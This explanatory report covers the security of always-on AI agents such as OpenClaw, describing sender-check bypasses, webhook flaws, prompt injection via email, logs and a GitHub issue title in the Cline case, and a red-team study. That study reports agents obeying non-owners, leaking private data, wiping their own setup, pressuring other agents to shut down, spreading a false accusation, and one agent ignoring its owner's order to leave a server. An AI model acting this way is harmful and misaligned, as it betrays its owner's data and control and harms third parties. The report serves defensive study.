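# Attacks through messaging channels, tools and skills on AI agents that act between sessions

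## How a message becomes an action in an always-on agent

An always-on agent is a language model in software that runs continuously, uses tools and can act when no user is present. People reach it through apps they already have, such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or email, and typically let it read files, browse the web, run commands on a computer and send messages. A chatbot, by contrast, waits for its user to write, replies and then stops, and the user is there to read the reply.

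A stranger's message or a timer can prompt an always-on agent to start work. The agent may then output a command that the software carries out before anyone has looked at it. The agent also keeps records. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that errors, planted text and private information can outlast the exchange that introduced them and affect later behaviour on other channels or towards other users.

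An agent's owner is the person who sets it up and whose instructions it should follow. Anyone else whose words can reach the agent is an outsider, whether or not the owner knows them. Outsiders include a colleague in a shared Slack room and whoever wrote a web page that the agent opens.

### OpenClaw

The best-documented always-on agent is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program. People run it on their own computer or on a server and connect it to a model of their choice, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. He renamed it CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot in early January 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, then complained about the trademark, and Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on January 27 and to OpenClaw three days later. Reports from that winter about Clawdbot,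 Moltbot and OpenClaw concern the same software.

OpenClaw spread very fast. By March 2, 2026 it had 247,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, later counted more than 330,000. Interest grew alongside Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January. In February Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. In March the Chinese government moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

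Version 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026, with easier installation, a new interface and sessions that several people can share. The technology site The Register objected that the sandbox was still off by default. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent's actions can reach. Several other defaults changed during 2026, so an attack that worked in February may not work, or may work differently, on an installation from November.

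### The path of one message

Suppose the owner asks the agent on Telegram what is on their calendar tomorrow and whether it will rain. To answer, the agent has to check the calendar and a weather page.

Telegram is one of the agent's channels, the messaging services it uses to communicate. Telegram delivers the message to a channel adapter, the code that connects one channel to the agent and checks who sent a message. The adapter receives the message in Telegram's own format, with the text, the sender's account number and the chat it came from. Wang and colleagues describe how the software converts requests from all platforms into one internal format, so the later stages work the same way whether a message came from Telegram or Slack.

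The next step is the sender check, which usually relies on an allowlist, a list of permitted senders with all others refused. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenClaw can require a pairing code for direct messages from unknown people. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft about who might attack the system and how, places this check at the first of five trust boundaries, which are points where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and should be checked. Sender checks can have flaws, but here the owner's account is on the list, so the message passes. Because the check covers the account and not the text, if the owner forwards a stranger's letter, the stranger's words come in with the owner's authority.

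In OpenClaw, the adapters and the sender check are part of the gateway, the central program that authenticates connections and routes messages among channels, model and tools. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one long-running gateway per machine holds the connections to every channel, including WhatsApp, Signal and the built-in web chat. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. Phones and laptops can also join as devices and give the agent access to functions such as the camera, screen recording or location.

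The gateway now has to pick a session: one running conversation with its own transcript, which the model reads at each turn. The choice depends on where the message came from. OpenClaw's *Session management* gives the defaults:

- All direct messages share one session, whatever the channel.
- Each group chat or room has its own.
- Each run of a scheduled job starts a fresh one.

The shared session is convenient for a single owner, who can ask something on a phone and follow up from a laptop. It works badly when several people can write to the agent, because they all share one conversation. OpenClaw warns that one person's private messages would then be visible to another, and recommends a setting that separates conversations by channel and sender. The draft threat model lists "session isolation" as its second trust boundary and identifies a session by agent, channel and correspondent, which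 matches the recommended setting better than the default.

Once the session is free (OpenClaw handles one run at a time in each), the software assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the opening part combines the program's base instructions, text about the available skills, the owner's standing files and any settings for this run. The conversation so far follows, and then the new question about tomorrow. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model can't access even the agent's history and abilities until the software adds them to the context window.

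The package also has a maximum size. When a conversation approaches it, OpenClaw replaces older parts with a summary, a step its developers call compaction. Ying and colleagues describe a widely publicised case in which compaction caused harm without any attacker. An agent was working through a very large email thread when compaction dropped the owner's early instruction not to delete any emails, and the agent deleted the whole inbox. The instruction existed only as text in the window, and no other part of the system enforced it.

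The model can produce a text reply or a tool call, which is output that the software carries out as an action. In the calendar example, the model first requests tomorrow's entries. The software checks that the request has the right form, runs it and adds the result to the context. The model reads the whole context again, including the entries, and requests a weather page. The software adds the page's text to the context too. On the third pass, the model has the information it needs and writes an answer.

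The form check catches errors such as a number where a date should be, but a well-formed request to mail the calendar to a stranger would pass. Rules about which tools an agent may use, requests for the owner's approval, and the sandbox are meant to stop such a request. OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about the sandbox. The draft threat model describes it as the default place for tool calls to run, while OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes it as something an owner may enable, which agrees with The Register's account of version 2.0. An owner would do well to check the actual setting.

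Real tasks can take many more rounds than this one. By default, OpenClaw lets each model attempt run for up to 48 hours, so a single message can keep an agent working unattended for two days.

Finally, the answer goes back through the gateway and the Telegram adapter to the owner's phone. The software saves the exchange, including tool results, in the session's transcript. OpenClaw does not reset sessions automatically unless the owner asks it to. The weather page, which a stranger wrote, is now part of the owner's main conversation, and the model may read it again when the next message arrives.

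### Standing files and skills

When a session starts, OpenClaw loads most of the agent's workspace, a folder of plain text files with standing instructions, a persona and memory. The model therefore reads several pages of text before the owner's question.

| File | Content | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, priorities, how to use memory | Every session |
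| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | The owner's private main session, not group chats |
| Daily notes | One log file per day | Mostly on demand |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Checklist for periodic wake-ups | While heartbeats were on, in early 2026; a database entry has since replaced it |

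The workspace is also the default folder for the agent's file tools. The agent routinely writes to MEMORY.md and the daily notes, and without further restrictions it can also edit AGENTS.md and SOUL.md, which tell it how to behave. Anyone who can steer the agent's tool calls may therefore be able to pollute its memory or change its instructions.

Skills add more text of the same sort. A skill is an installable folder that teaches the agent a task. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, its core is a file named SKILL.md that contains a short description and instructions. Wang and colleagues note that the folder may also hold reference documents, templates and scripts. Many skills come from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. A skill in the workspace takes precedence over a built-in skill with the same name, so a newly installed skill can replace a function the owner relies on without the owner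 noticing. OpenClaw advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. The advice is sound because some skills are malicious, but following it is a lot of work for a user who installed the skill to save time.

### Waking without a message

Two mechanisms start the agent when nobody has written to it.

A heartbeat is a periodic wake-up in which the agent checks its tasks and sources. The default interval is 30 minutes (48 wake-ups a day), or an hour with certain Anthropic logins, as it was in the spring of 2026. According to OpenClaw's documentation in April 2026, the standard wake-up prompt told the model to read HEARTBEAT.md and "follow it strictly", and to answer with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. The software discarded that answer, so an uneventful heartbeat added nothing to the owner's chat.

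OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes the newer arrangement. The checklist is now stored in a database, recurring checks are separate scheduled jobs, and alerts, which previously went nowhere by default, go to the owner's direct messages. The agent can still rewrite its checklist during a heartbeat, so one wake-up can set the instructions for the next. A heartbeat that reports nothing is still a full turn with tools. OpenClaw's web interface hides heartbeat prompts and all-clear answers, but the transcript can keep them.

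By default, heartbeats run in the main session, the shared conversation that also holds the owner's direct messages. According to OpenClaw's *The main session*, activity in group chats queues up there as short notices, which the agent sees at the owner's next message or the next heartbeat, whichever comes first. The agent can also open the group conversations to catch up. The model may therefore read an outsider's post in a family or work group within half an hour, while the owner is asleep, in a session with access to the owner's private history. If the owner turns on separate sessions for each sender, OpenClaw stops watching groups from the main session.

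A scheduled job, or cron job, is a task the agent runs at a set time. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* explains that the gateway keeps the timetable and wakes the agent when a job is due, and that the result can go to a chat, another web service or nowhere. The timetable is stored on disk, so it survives a restart. A job can run in a fresh session or, as OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* describes for earlier versions, wait for the next heartbeat and run in the main conversation. The choice matters because only the main conversation gives the job all the accumulated history.

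### Similar products

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, now also has both of OpenClaw's kinds of wake-up. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a heartbeat as an instruction that the user attaches to the current conversation, for example to check a deployment every ten minutes. It fires only while the conversation is idle, and the model receives it as an ordinary user message along with the full conversation history. Cron jobs instead run in a fresh, isolated session each time. Hermes's standing files also share names with OpenClaw's. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* covers SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and a memory that the agent writes for itself. Hermes assembles these files at the start of a session, so an edit takes effect only in the next session. That delay could make it harder to trace a harmful edit to its cause.

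Other products build on OpenClaw directly. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs it inside a sandbox. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* lists the usual OpenClaw files, including SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, which are all in the sandbox and are used at the start of every session. The sandbox protects the rest of the computer from the agent, but it protects these files less, and the agent still reads and follows them. NanoClaw, a smaller alternative, makes containers (a common form of sandbox) a basic part of its design. The Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai have announced services based on OpenClaw, and by May 2026 Microsoft was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop product based on OpenClaw. OpenClaw's design and many of its weak points therefore reach people who have never installed it.

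### Prompt injection

Nearly every stage so far has added text to the context window, and some of that text came from outsiders. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker sends it to the agent, say as a Telegram message, and indirect if the attacker places it in content that the agent reads while working. Wang and colleagues list web pages, retrieved documents, emails and tool output as places to hide indirect injections. In the calendar example, the weather page could contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that instructs AI assistants to do something besides reporting the weather. Sender checks would not stop this attack, because the owner sent the question and the attacker never contacted the agent.

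The software cannot simply tell the model which text to obey, because the owner's question, the rules in AGENTS.md and the text of the weather page all reach the model as one stream. The model has to infer from the wording and context what counts as an instruction. Ying and colleagues, who write that "instructions are data", compare the problem with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending their own command to the database separately from the name, so that the database never executes the name. A language model has no equivalent way to receive instructions separately.

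Developers label the parts of the stream, and models learn in training to give more weight to text marked as coming from the developer or the user than to text marked as a tool's result. According to its draft threat model, OpenClaw also wraps fetched pages, emails and similar material in tags with a random element and adds a security notice. The random element is a sensible precaution because an attacker would have to guess the closing tag to fake the end of the untrusted part. But the labels are also text in the stream, and the model's learned tendency to respect them can fail. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which forged role labels blurred the line between a user's instructions and a tool's output.

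A chatbot has the same weakness, but an injection there mostly produces a wrong or unpleasant answer. An always-on agent turns model output into commands and messages. Jin and colleagues sort attackers' possible goals into three groups: diverting the agent to a different task, extracting private information, and carrying out destructive acts such as deleting files.

### Willison's three conditions

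An agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An attacker who gets text into the model's context can ask it to fetch the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft.

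The rain question already meets all three conditions. The calendar is private, the weather page is untrusted, and the tool that fetched the page can also send data out, because the web address it requests can contain information. An agent with only an email account meets them too, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send mail. This is awkward for the owner of an always-on agent, because the combination Willison warns about is close to what the product is for.

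The test only concerns leaks, and an injected instruction to delete files can work without access to private data or a way to send it out. The test is also easy to apply too narrowly, one task at a time. In a session that never resets, untrusted text from a weather page read on Monday can still be in the context on Thursday, when the owner asks the agent to open a bank statement.

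## How the agent decides whose messages to accept

Owners can decide who may message an agent, though they cannot vet every web page it opens. OpenClaw has separate policies for direct messages and groups, and owners can set them differently on each channel.

### Direct messages

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* gives four policies for direct messages, as of September 2026:

| Policy | Who gets through |
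|---|---|
| Pairing (default) | People the owner has approved. A stranger who writes receives a code, and the agent ignores them until the owner approves it. |
| Allowlist | People on the list. Strangers receive no code. |
| Open | Anyone, once the owner has added a wildcard to the list. |
| Disabled | Nobody. |

With pairing, the owner doesn't have to look up account numbers. A friend writes to the agent, receives a code and gives it to the owner, who approves it by typing a command. The code expires after an hour. Each channel holds at most three pending requests, and the agent doesn't resend the code to a stranger who keeps writing.

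The owner can still approve the wrong person. OpenClaw's *Initial access (AML.TA0004)*, part of the project's draft threat model, lists looking over someone's shoulder and social engineering among the ways to exploit a code. It rates the remaining risk as medium and recommends a shorter window and a confirmation step. The first approval deserves the most care because, if nobody is command owner yet, OpenClaw gives that role to the approved sender. Later approvals don't change it. Someone who tests a new installation by asking a friend to write first may therefore make the friend command owner.

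### Groups

On WhatsApp the agent uses its owner's account, so it can see the groups the owner belongs to, including those full of strangers. A group message therefore has to pass more checks than a direct one. OpenClaw's *Groups* describes these checks as of October 2026.

The software checks the group policy first. "Disabled" drops every group message. "Open" skips the allowlists. The default, "allowlist", accepts only the groups and senders that the owner has listed, and an empty list blocks everything. The software then checks for a mention, because by default the agent responds in a group only when someone addresses it. On several channels a reply to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but the allowlist still blocks replies from unlisted senders.

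Approval by pairing covers direct messages only, so a paired friend still can't command the agent in a group. But on WhatsApp, Telegram and several other channels, entries that the owner typed into the direct-message allowlist also apply to groups unless the owner has written a separate group allowlist.

These defaults are sensible, but the code has not always followed them. BlueBubbles, an optional plugin for iMessage, had two such faults. In versions before 2026.2.22, an empty allowlist made the pairing and allowlist policies ineffective, so an owner who had listed nobody in effect accepted messages from anyone, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. In a later version, 2026.2.25, people paired only for direct messages could pass the group sender check, according to GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026). The adapter for Feishu, a Chinese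 workplace app, could mistake an emoji reaction in a group for a direct chat, which let the sender skip both the group allowlist and the mention rule, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-32924* (2026).

Empty allowlists remain confusing because an empty group allowlist blocks messages, while an empty channel allowlist leaves that channel's slash commands (typed controls that, for example, change a session's settings) effectively open. The owner can avoid this by explicitly listing who may use commands.

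### Names that other people can take

Every policy above assumes that the software knows who sent a message. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) studied the project's advisories, which are public notices of security flaws. By mid-April 2026, 119 of them concerned channels. The close analysis covers only 35, the number in the February snapshot:

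- 13 let senders bypass an allowlist.
- 10 involved missing or faulty checks on webhooks, the requests through which some platforms deliver messages.
- 12 leaked information such as passwords, or let injected content into the agent's input.

The proportions may not hold for the other 84. The growth from 35 to 119 doesn't show that the adapters got worse, since more researchers were looking.

All 13 bypasses happened because the adapter tied the owner's permission to a name that someone else could take, rather than to the person the owner meant.

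The simplest case is in Nextcloud Talk, the chat service in the self-hosted office suite Nextcloud. Every user has a fixed ID and a display name that they can change at any time. The adapter accepted a message if either one matched an entry on the owner's list of allowed senders. If the owner had listed the ID "alice", another user on the server could change their display name to "alice", which requires no special rights, and the adapter would accept their messages. OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) scores the flaw at 9.3 out of 10. It affected only people who had installed the optional Nextcloud Talk plugin, and version 2026.2.6 fixed it.

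Telegram gives each account a permanent number and lets the user choose a username. OpenClaw accepted either to identify a trusted sender. Usernames are unique, so an attacker could not copy one in use, but if a trusted contact gave up a username, whoever claimed it next would inherit access to the agent. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) scores this at 6.9 on the same scale. The lower score makes sense because the attacker has to wait for a name to become free.

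In both cases, the developers deliberately matched by name. They had written tests to confirm that this worked, and the tests passed. Names are also much easier for an owner to type than a long number. After the Telegram fix, the developers reversed one of these tests, so it now confirms that the software blocks a username.

Both repairs mainly involved deleting code. The platforms already sent a fixed identifier with every message, and the adapters already checked it, so the developers only had to remove matching by name. In Nextcloud Talk, the function that checks the list no longer receives the display name. Any other code that still expects a match by name causes a build error.

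Deletion alone would have locked out people whom owners had listed by username. OpenClaw therefore added a repair command that looks up the Telegram account number behind each username and rewrites the list. The command can only find the account that holds the username at that moment, so if the name has already changed hands, the new holder gets permanent access. In April 2026, two months after the fix, OpenClaw's *Groups* documentation still stated that usernames would match.

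### Why the mistake kept coming back

Developers wrote each of the 15 OpenClaw adapters in the study around its own platform's conventions. No shared code decided which identifier to check, so each developer chose between the readable name and the fixed identifier that the platform supplied, although every affected platform's documentation explained the difference. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for checking identity would have prevented all 13 bypasses.

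That is plausible for those 13, but later findings show that the function would have to cover more than the comparison. IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (June 2026) reported that the security engineer Philip Garabandic had found the same weakness in five more places. He used an AI-driven tool to look for patterns from earlier OpenClaw flaws. According to VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, the affected channels were Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams.

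In these cases, the error occurred at startup, when the adapter looked up the names on the allowlist and replaced them with fixed account numbers. An attacker who took a listed name before the next restart could get their own number onto the list. The adapter would then admit them even if it compared account numbers correctly while running.

Discord and Matrix were already among the 13 bypasses, so earlier repairs had not removed the problem even within those adapters. Version 2026.5.3 fixed the display-name flaws in Slack and Zalo, according to OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* and *CVE-2026-53857* (2026). The Discord fix came in 2026.5.7, according to *CVE-2026-53849* in the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

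Matching people by name also caused problems after the agent had accepted their messages. An owner can give people in the same group different tools, for example by letting only one colleague run commands. GitLab's *GHSA-wpph-cjgr-7c39* (2026) describes how a group member's changeable name could match the entry for someone with more rights. OpenClaw now requires each entry to state whether it refers to an account ID, a phone number, a username or a display name, so an owner can still use a display name, but only deliberately.

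### Webhooks

A fixed account number helps only if the platform supplied it. Some adapters open a connection to the platform and receive messages through it. Others use a webhook, which is a web address that the owner gives the platform. Whenever a message arrives, the platform sends that address a request containing the text and the sender's account number.

Anyone who learns the address can also send requests to it. If the adapter doesn't verify where requests come from, a stranger can imitate the platform's format and put the owner's account number in the sender field. The allowlist check then matches the number and accepts the message, even though the stranger has neither accessed the owner's account nor joined the platform.

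Platforms use signatures to prevent forged or altered requests. In the common method, HMAC-SHA256, the platform and the adapter share a secret key. The platform calculates a short code from the key and the contents of the request, and sends it with the request. The adapter repeats the calculation and refuses the request if the results differ. Someone without the key can't produce the right code, and changing even one character of the message makes the code invalid.

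The signature proves only that the platform sent the request. It would not have stopped the attack on Nextcloud Talk, where the server correctly reported that a user was calling themselves "alice".

Suwansathit and colleagues describe ten webhook advisories, including ones for the adapter for the phone service Telnyx, which lacked the check, and the Telegram adapter, which skipped it when it should not have. The adapter for Twilio, another phone service, could optionally exempt requests from the same machine. Many servers receive internet traffic through a proxy, a program that passes requests on to the right application. If the proxy runs on the same machine as OpenClaw, requests from anywhere can look local. The documentation called the option "less secure", which greatly understated the risk. The developers fixed the flaw by removing the exemption.

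The last 12 of the 35 advisories concern adapters that authenticated the platform properly but then mishandled the data. One adapter wrote Telegram bot tokens into its debugging logs. A bot token works like a password for the agent's Telegram account, so anyone who can read the log can operate that account. OpenClaw's threat model rates the remaining risk of token theft as high, because the software stores tokens on disk as plain text and relies on file permissions to protect them.

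### Graded identity checks

OpenClaw has since built much of the shared check that Suwansathit and colleagues recommended. OpenClaw's *Channel ingress API*, as of November 2026, describes an experimental arrangement in which adapters report the facts about a message and the program's core decides whether to admit it. Each adapter also has to state how well its platform vouches for an identifier. There are four grades, from strongest to weakest:

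- *Verified*: a trusted connection tied this exact identifier to this sender.
- *Asserted*: a trusted service vouched for the sender, but not for this exact identifier.
- *Unverified*: the identifier is exact and stable, but nobody has proved that it belongs to the sender.
- *Mutable*: the identifier can change or several people can share it, as with a display name.

When a sender matches an allowlist entry, the core takes the grade of the entry and the grade of the sender's identifier and keeps the weaker one. It admits the sender if

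min(entry grade, sender grade) ≥ required grade.

The required grade is "asserted" by default. A match on a display name is graded "mutable", so it fails. The core grades only the particular pair that matched, so a weak secondary email address doesn't lower the grade of a match on a verified one.

The grades for account identifiers differ by channel:

| Channel | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | Verified | Discord supplies the user ID over the bot's authenticated connection |
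| Google Chat | Verified | The adapter checks Google's signed token before reading the message |
| Mattermost | Verified | The server supplies the author's ID over an authenticated connection |
| Slack | Asserted | Messages can arrive through a relay that does not prove the exact sender |
| Microsoft Teams | Asserted | Microsoft authenticates the delivery, but the adapter cannot prove every form of the ID |
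| IRC | Asserted | The chat server vouches for the connection, not for ownership of an account |

The new arrangement also addresses the startup flaw. Adapters are supposed to pass the owner's original entries to the core instead of preparing their own lists, so the core can detect that an entry was a name.

The protection still depends on adapter developers being honest and careful. The core can't check with Discord or Slack who sent a message, so it has to accept the adapter's grade. For plugins written to the older interface, an identifier without a warning label counts as "asserted", which is enough to pass. A developer who mistakes a changeable name for a permanent ID could therefore repeat the old error. Owners can also turn name matching back on, although OpenClaw's security audit counts the entries that depend on it.

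In its threat model, OpenClaw lists the core mechanism as finished and the move to "verified" on each channel as still to do. It rates spoofing an allowed sender as unlikely but high-impact, and says some channels remain vulnerable. IRC is an obvious concern because its grade passes the default check without proof that the sender owns an account.

### What a correct sender check still lets through

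If someone takes over the owner's Telegram account or picks up their unlocked phone, the intruder's messages reach the agent with the correct account number. The platform's signature is genuine, and the grade may be "verified". With OpenClaw's default shared session, the intruder can also ask the agent about the owner's earlier direct messages from other channels.

Text from other people can arrive inside an allowed message. OpenClaw controls who may trigger the agent separately from what the model may read. By default, the model receives quoted messages, forwarded material and thread history regardless of who wrote them. A stricter setting keeps only material from allowed senders, and another also keeps a message that someone explicitly quotes. Neither setting can filter out a stranger's words that the owner has copied into a new message.

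OpenClaw treats a report that shows only this kind of exposure as a suggestion for hardening, not as a security bypass. The default is practical because people often quote a message to get help with it. But an owner may not realize that the words of people outside the allowlist can still reach the model.

Group history can expose the model to messages from people who aren't allowed to give the agent requests. Suppose the owner has allowed the agent into a club's chat but listed only themselves as a sender. A guest posts something without mentioning the agent, and the software can keep that post as background. When the owner later mentions the agent and asks for a summary, the model reads the guest's post along with the request. OpenClaw chooses the available tools according to who made the request, so the model has the owner's tools when it reads the guest's text.

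Some group members may have permission to make requests without deserving the owner's full trust. OpenClaw considers an open group policy normal for a private room of family, friends or colleagues, and recommends sender lists or the mention rule where strangers can join or post. The mention rule prevents accidental activation, but a hostile member can still mention the agent. Restricting tools for each group or sender offers more protection. OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for people who may work against one another, because separate sessions keep their conversations apart but still share one machine and one configuration.

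## Instructions hidden in messages and other incoming content

An outsider's text can steer the agent in two ways. It can give an order, as when a line in an email tells AI assistants to forward the inbox. It can also supply a false claim that makes a harmful action look like something the owner would want. For example, an invoice reminder might claim that the owner has already agreed to let the assistant confirm payments. That email contains no order, and confirming the payment would be right if the claim were true.

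### What each route requires

| Route | What the attacker needs | When the model reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | A place on the allowlist, or an open policy | At once |
| Post in a shared group | Membership of the group | When someone asks for a summary, or when the agent catches up during a heartbeat |
| Email | An address | When the agent checks the inbox |
| Attachment | Any route that carries files | When the agent opens the file |
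| Web page | A page the agent will visit, or space on someone else's page | When the agent fetches the page |
| Calendar or issue-tracker entry | The ability to send an invitation or open an issue | When the agent checks the list, or at once if new entries wake it |
| Channel metadata | Control of a display name, title or file name | Together with the message or file |
| The agent's own logs | A network connection to the gateway | When the agent looks for the cause of a fault |

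Email is the easiest way to reach a particular agent, because most inboxes accept mail from anyone. A web page can reach many agents, but the attacker has to wait for them to open it. Anthropic's account of its browser-agent defences lists embedded documents, adverts and scripts that load with a page as possible carriers of attacks, so a reputable site can deliver one without its operator knowing.

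Metadata such as a display name or the title of a bug report can also carry instructions. It is easy to overlook because people treat it as a label.

### Log poisoning in OpenClaw

In early 2026, a stranger could get an OpenClaw agent to read their text without sending it through a messaging channel. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how the security company's researchers installed the agent, ran into configuration problems and asked the agent to fix them. The agent read its own logs to find the faults. The researchers looked at the same logs and found thousands of warnings, some of which contained text from outside programs.

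A program that connects to the gateway sends a few short fields about itself, such as which browser it is. If the connection closed early, OpenClaw copied two of these fields into its log without filtering them or limiting their length. The researchers could fit almost 14,800 characters into them without logging in. The text would then stay in the log until an owner asked the agent to investigate a problem. A stranger's instructions are especially risky then because the owner has just asked the model to make repairs.

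An attacker had to reach the gateway, but many owners had opened theirs to outside connections. Eye Security cites scan data showing more than 10,000 OpenClaw installations reachable over the internet.

The researchers disguised their text as a separate log entry and tested whether the agent would follow it. They never got this to work reliably, and in the test they describe, the agent recognised the attempt and warned them. They showed that injected text could reach the agent, but not that it could take control of it. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13. Their advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-G27F-9QJV-22PM* (2026), likewise describes an increased risk of injection.

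### The Cline triage bot

An injection against the coding tool Cline had much more serious results. On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added a bot, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests that people post as "issues" on the project's GitHub page. Though it was not a personal assistant like OpenClaw, it too could be triggered by a stranger's message, could run commands, and worked with nobody watching.

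The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the software pasted each issue's title straight into the model's instructions. An attacker could write a title that looked like a technical notice and told the bot to install a helper program. Installing it ran the attacker's code, so Claude had no opportunity to inspect the code first. When Khan tried this on his own copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 complied every time.

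The bot's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write on issues, but not change the code. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the bot could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal that job's publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for Cline's regular releases.

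Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026 and followed up three times without a useful answer. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes. The company then deleted the wrong token for npm, the public library from which developers install tools like Cline, according to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). On February 17 someone used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. That version stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the damage was slight, but the attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware.

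Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue showing that someone had used the trick against Cline on January 28, twelve days before Khan published, so Khan's publication did not cause the attack. That person had probably found the trick in Khan's public test project. Cline could have prevented the attack by acting on Khan's report in early January.

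Bargury concludes that the attacker stole the npm token through the bot. Rizwan describes the same route but doesn't explicitly say that the attacker used it. The evidence for Bargury's account is circumstantial but strong, and it includes the suspicious failures Khan had noticed in the nightly job between January 31 and February 3.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

The attacker in the Cline case needed only one well-written title, but people can also talk to agents at length. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what people could achieve this way. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents and encouraged twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks of interaction.

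Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine and had an email account and access to a Discord server with its owner, other people and at least one other agent. The agents could run any command and edit their own standing files. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed, so people prompted most of what the agents did.

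The agents obeyed almost anyone whose request didn't look harmful. Doug and Mira ran commands, listed files and transferred data for a researcher who was not their owner. Another researcher told Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records showing senders and subjects, though most of the records had nothing to do with the researcher. It then returned the full text of nine unrelated emails.

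Asking differently could get an agent to disclose information it had refused to give. Researchers planted personal details in an inbox managed by an AI agent called Jarvis. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number in one email, but when a researcher asked for the email itself, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details.

**Impersonation.** One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the account number had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, and Ash accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and persona files, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. OpenClaw's adapters had made a similar mistake with allowlists, but here the model itself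 misidentified the owner. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the standing instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without a reliable identifier.

After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same impersonation to give Ash a made-up accusation against a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its entire contact list and also tried to post it on Moltbook, but its account there was suspended.

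**The editable constitution.** Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a constitution for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could keep editing the document. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways, and a list of banned members. When reminded to check the constitution, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down and removed people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. An owner checking the memory file would have seen the same harmless-looking link before and after the attack.

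**Emotional pressure.** Ash had published a post that named six lab members without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy Ash offered. Ash removed researchers' names from its memory, showed what it had deleted and agreed to leave the server. It refused to erase its whole memory file, and it stayed on the server after its owner told it to. In a separate case, a researcher told Ash a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it checked with the researcher and then wiped its local email setup instead. The owner had to reinstall the setup, and the message remained on the email provider's server.

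Some requests led agents to waste resources. At a researcher's request, Ash and Flux answered each other's messages for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, which is not much for nine days. When asked simply to watch a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping point. Doug and Mira kept ever-longer records of their conversations with a researcher who had asked them to remember everything. About ten emails with 10-megabyte attachments put the email server out of action.

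Two other cases involved no attack. Quinn's replies about Hong Kong politics and about censorship in language models broke off with an unexplained error from Kimi's provider. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and they worked out together why Doug's method failed on Mira's machine.

Shapira and colleagues say many of the failures happened because the agents had no reliable way to tell whom they served. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful.

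### What the agents refused

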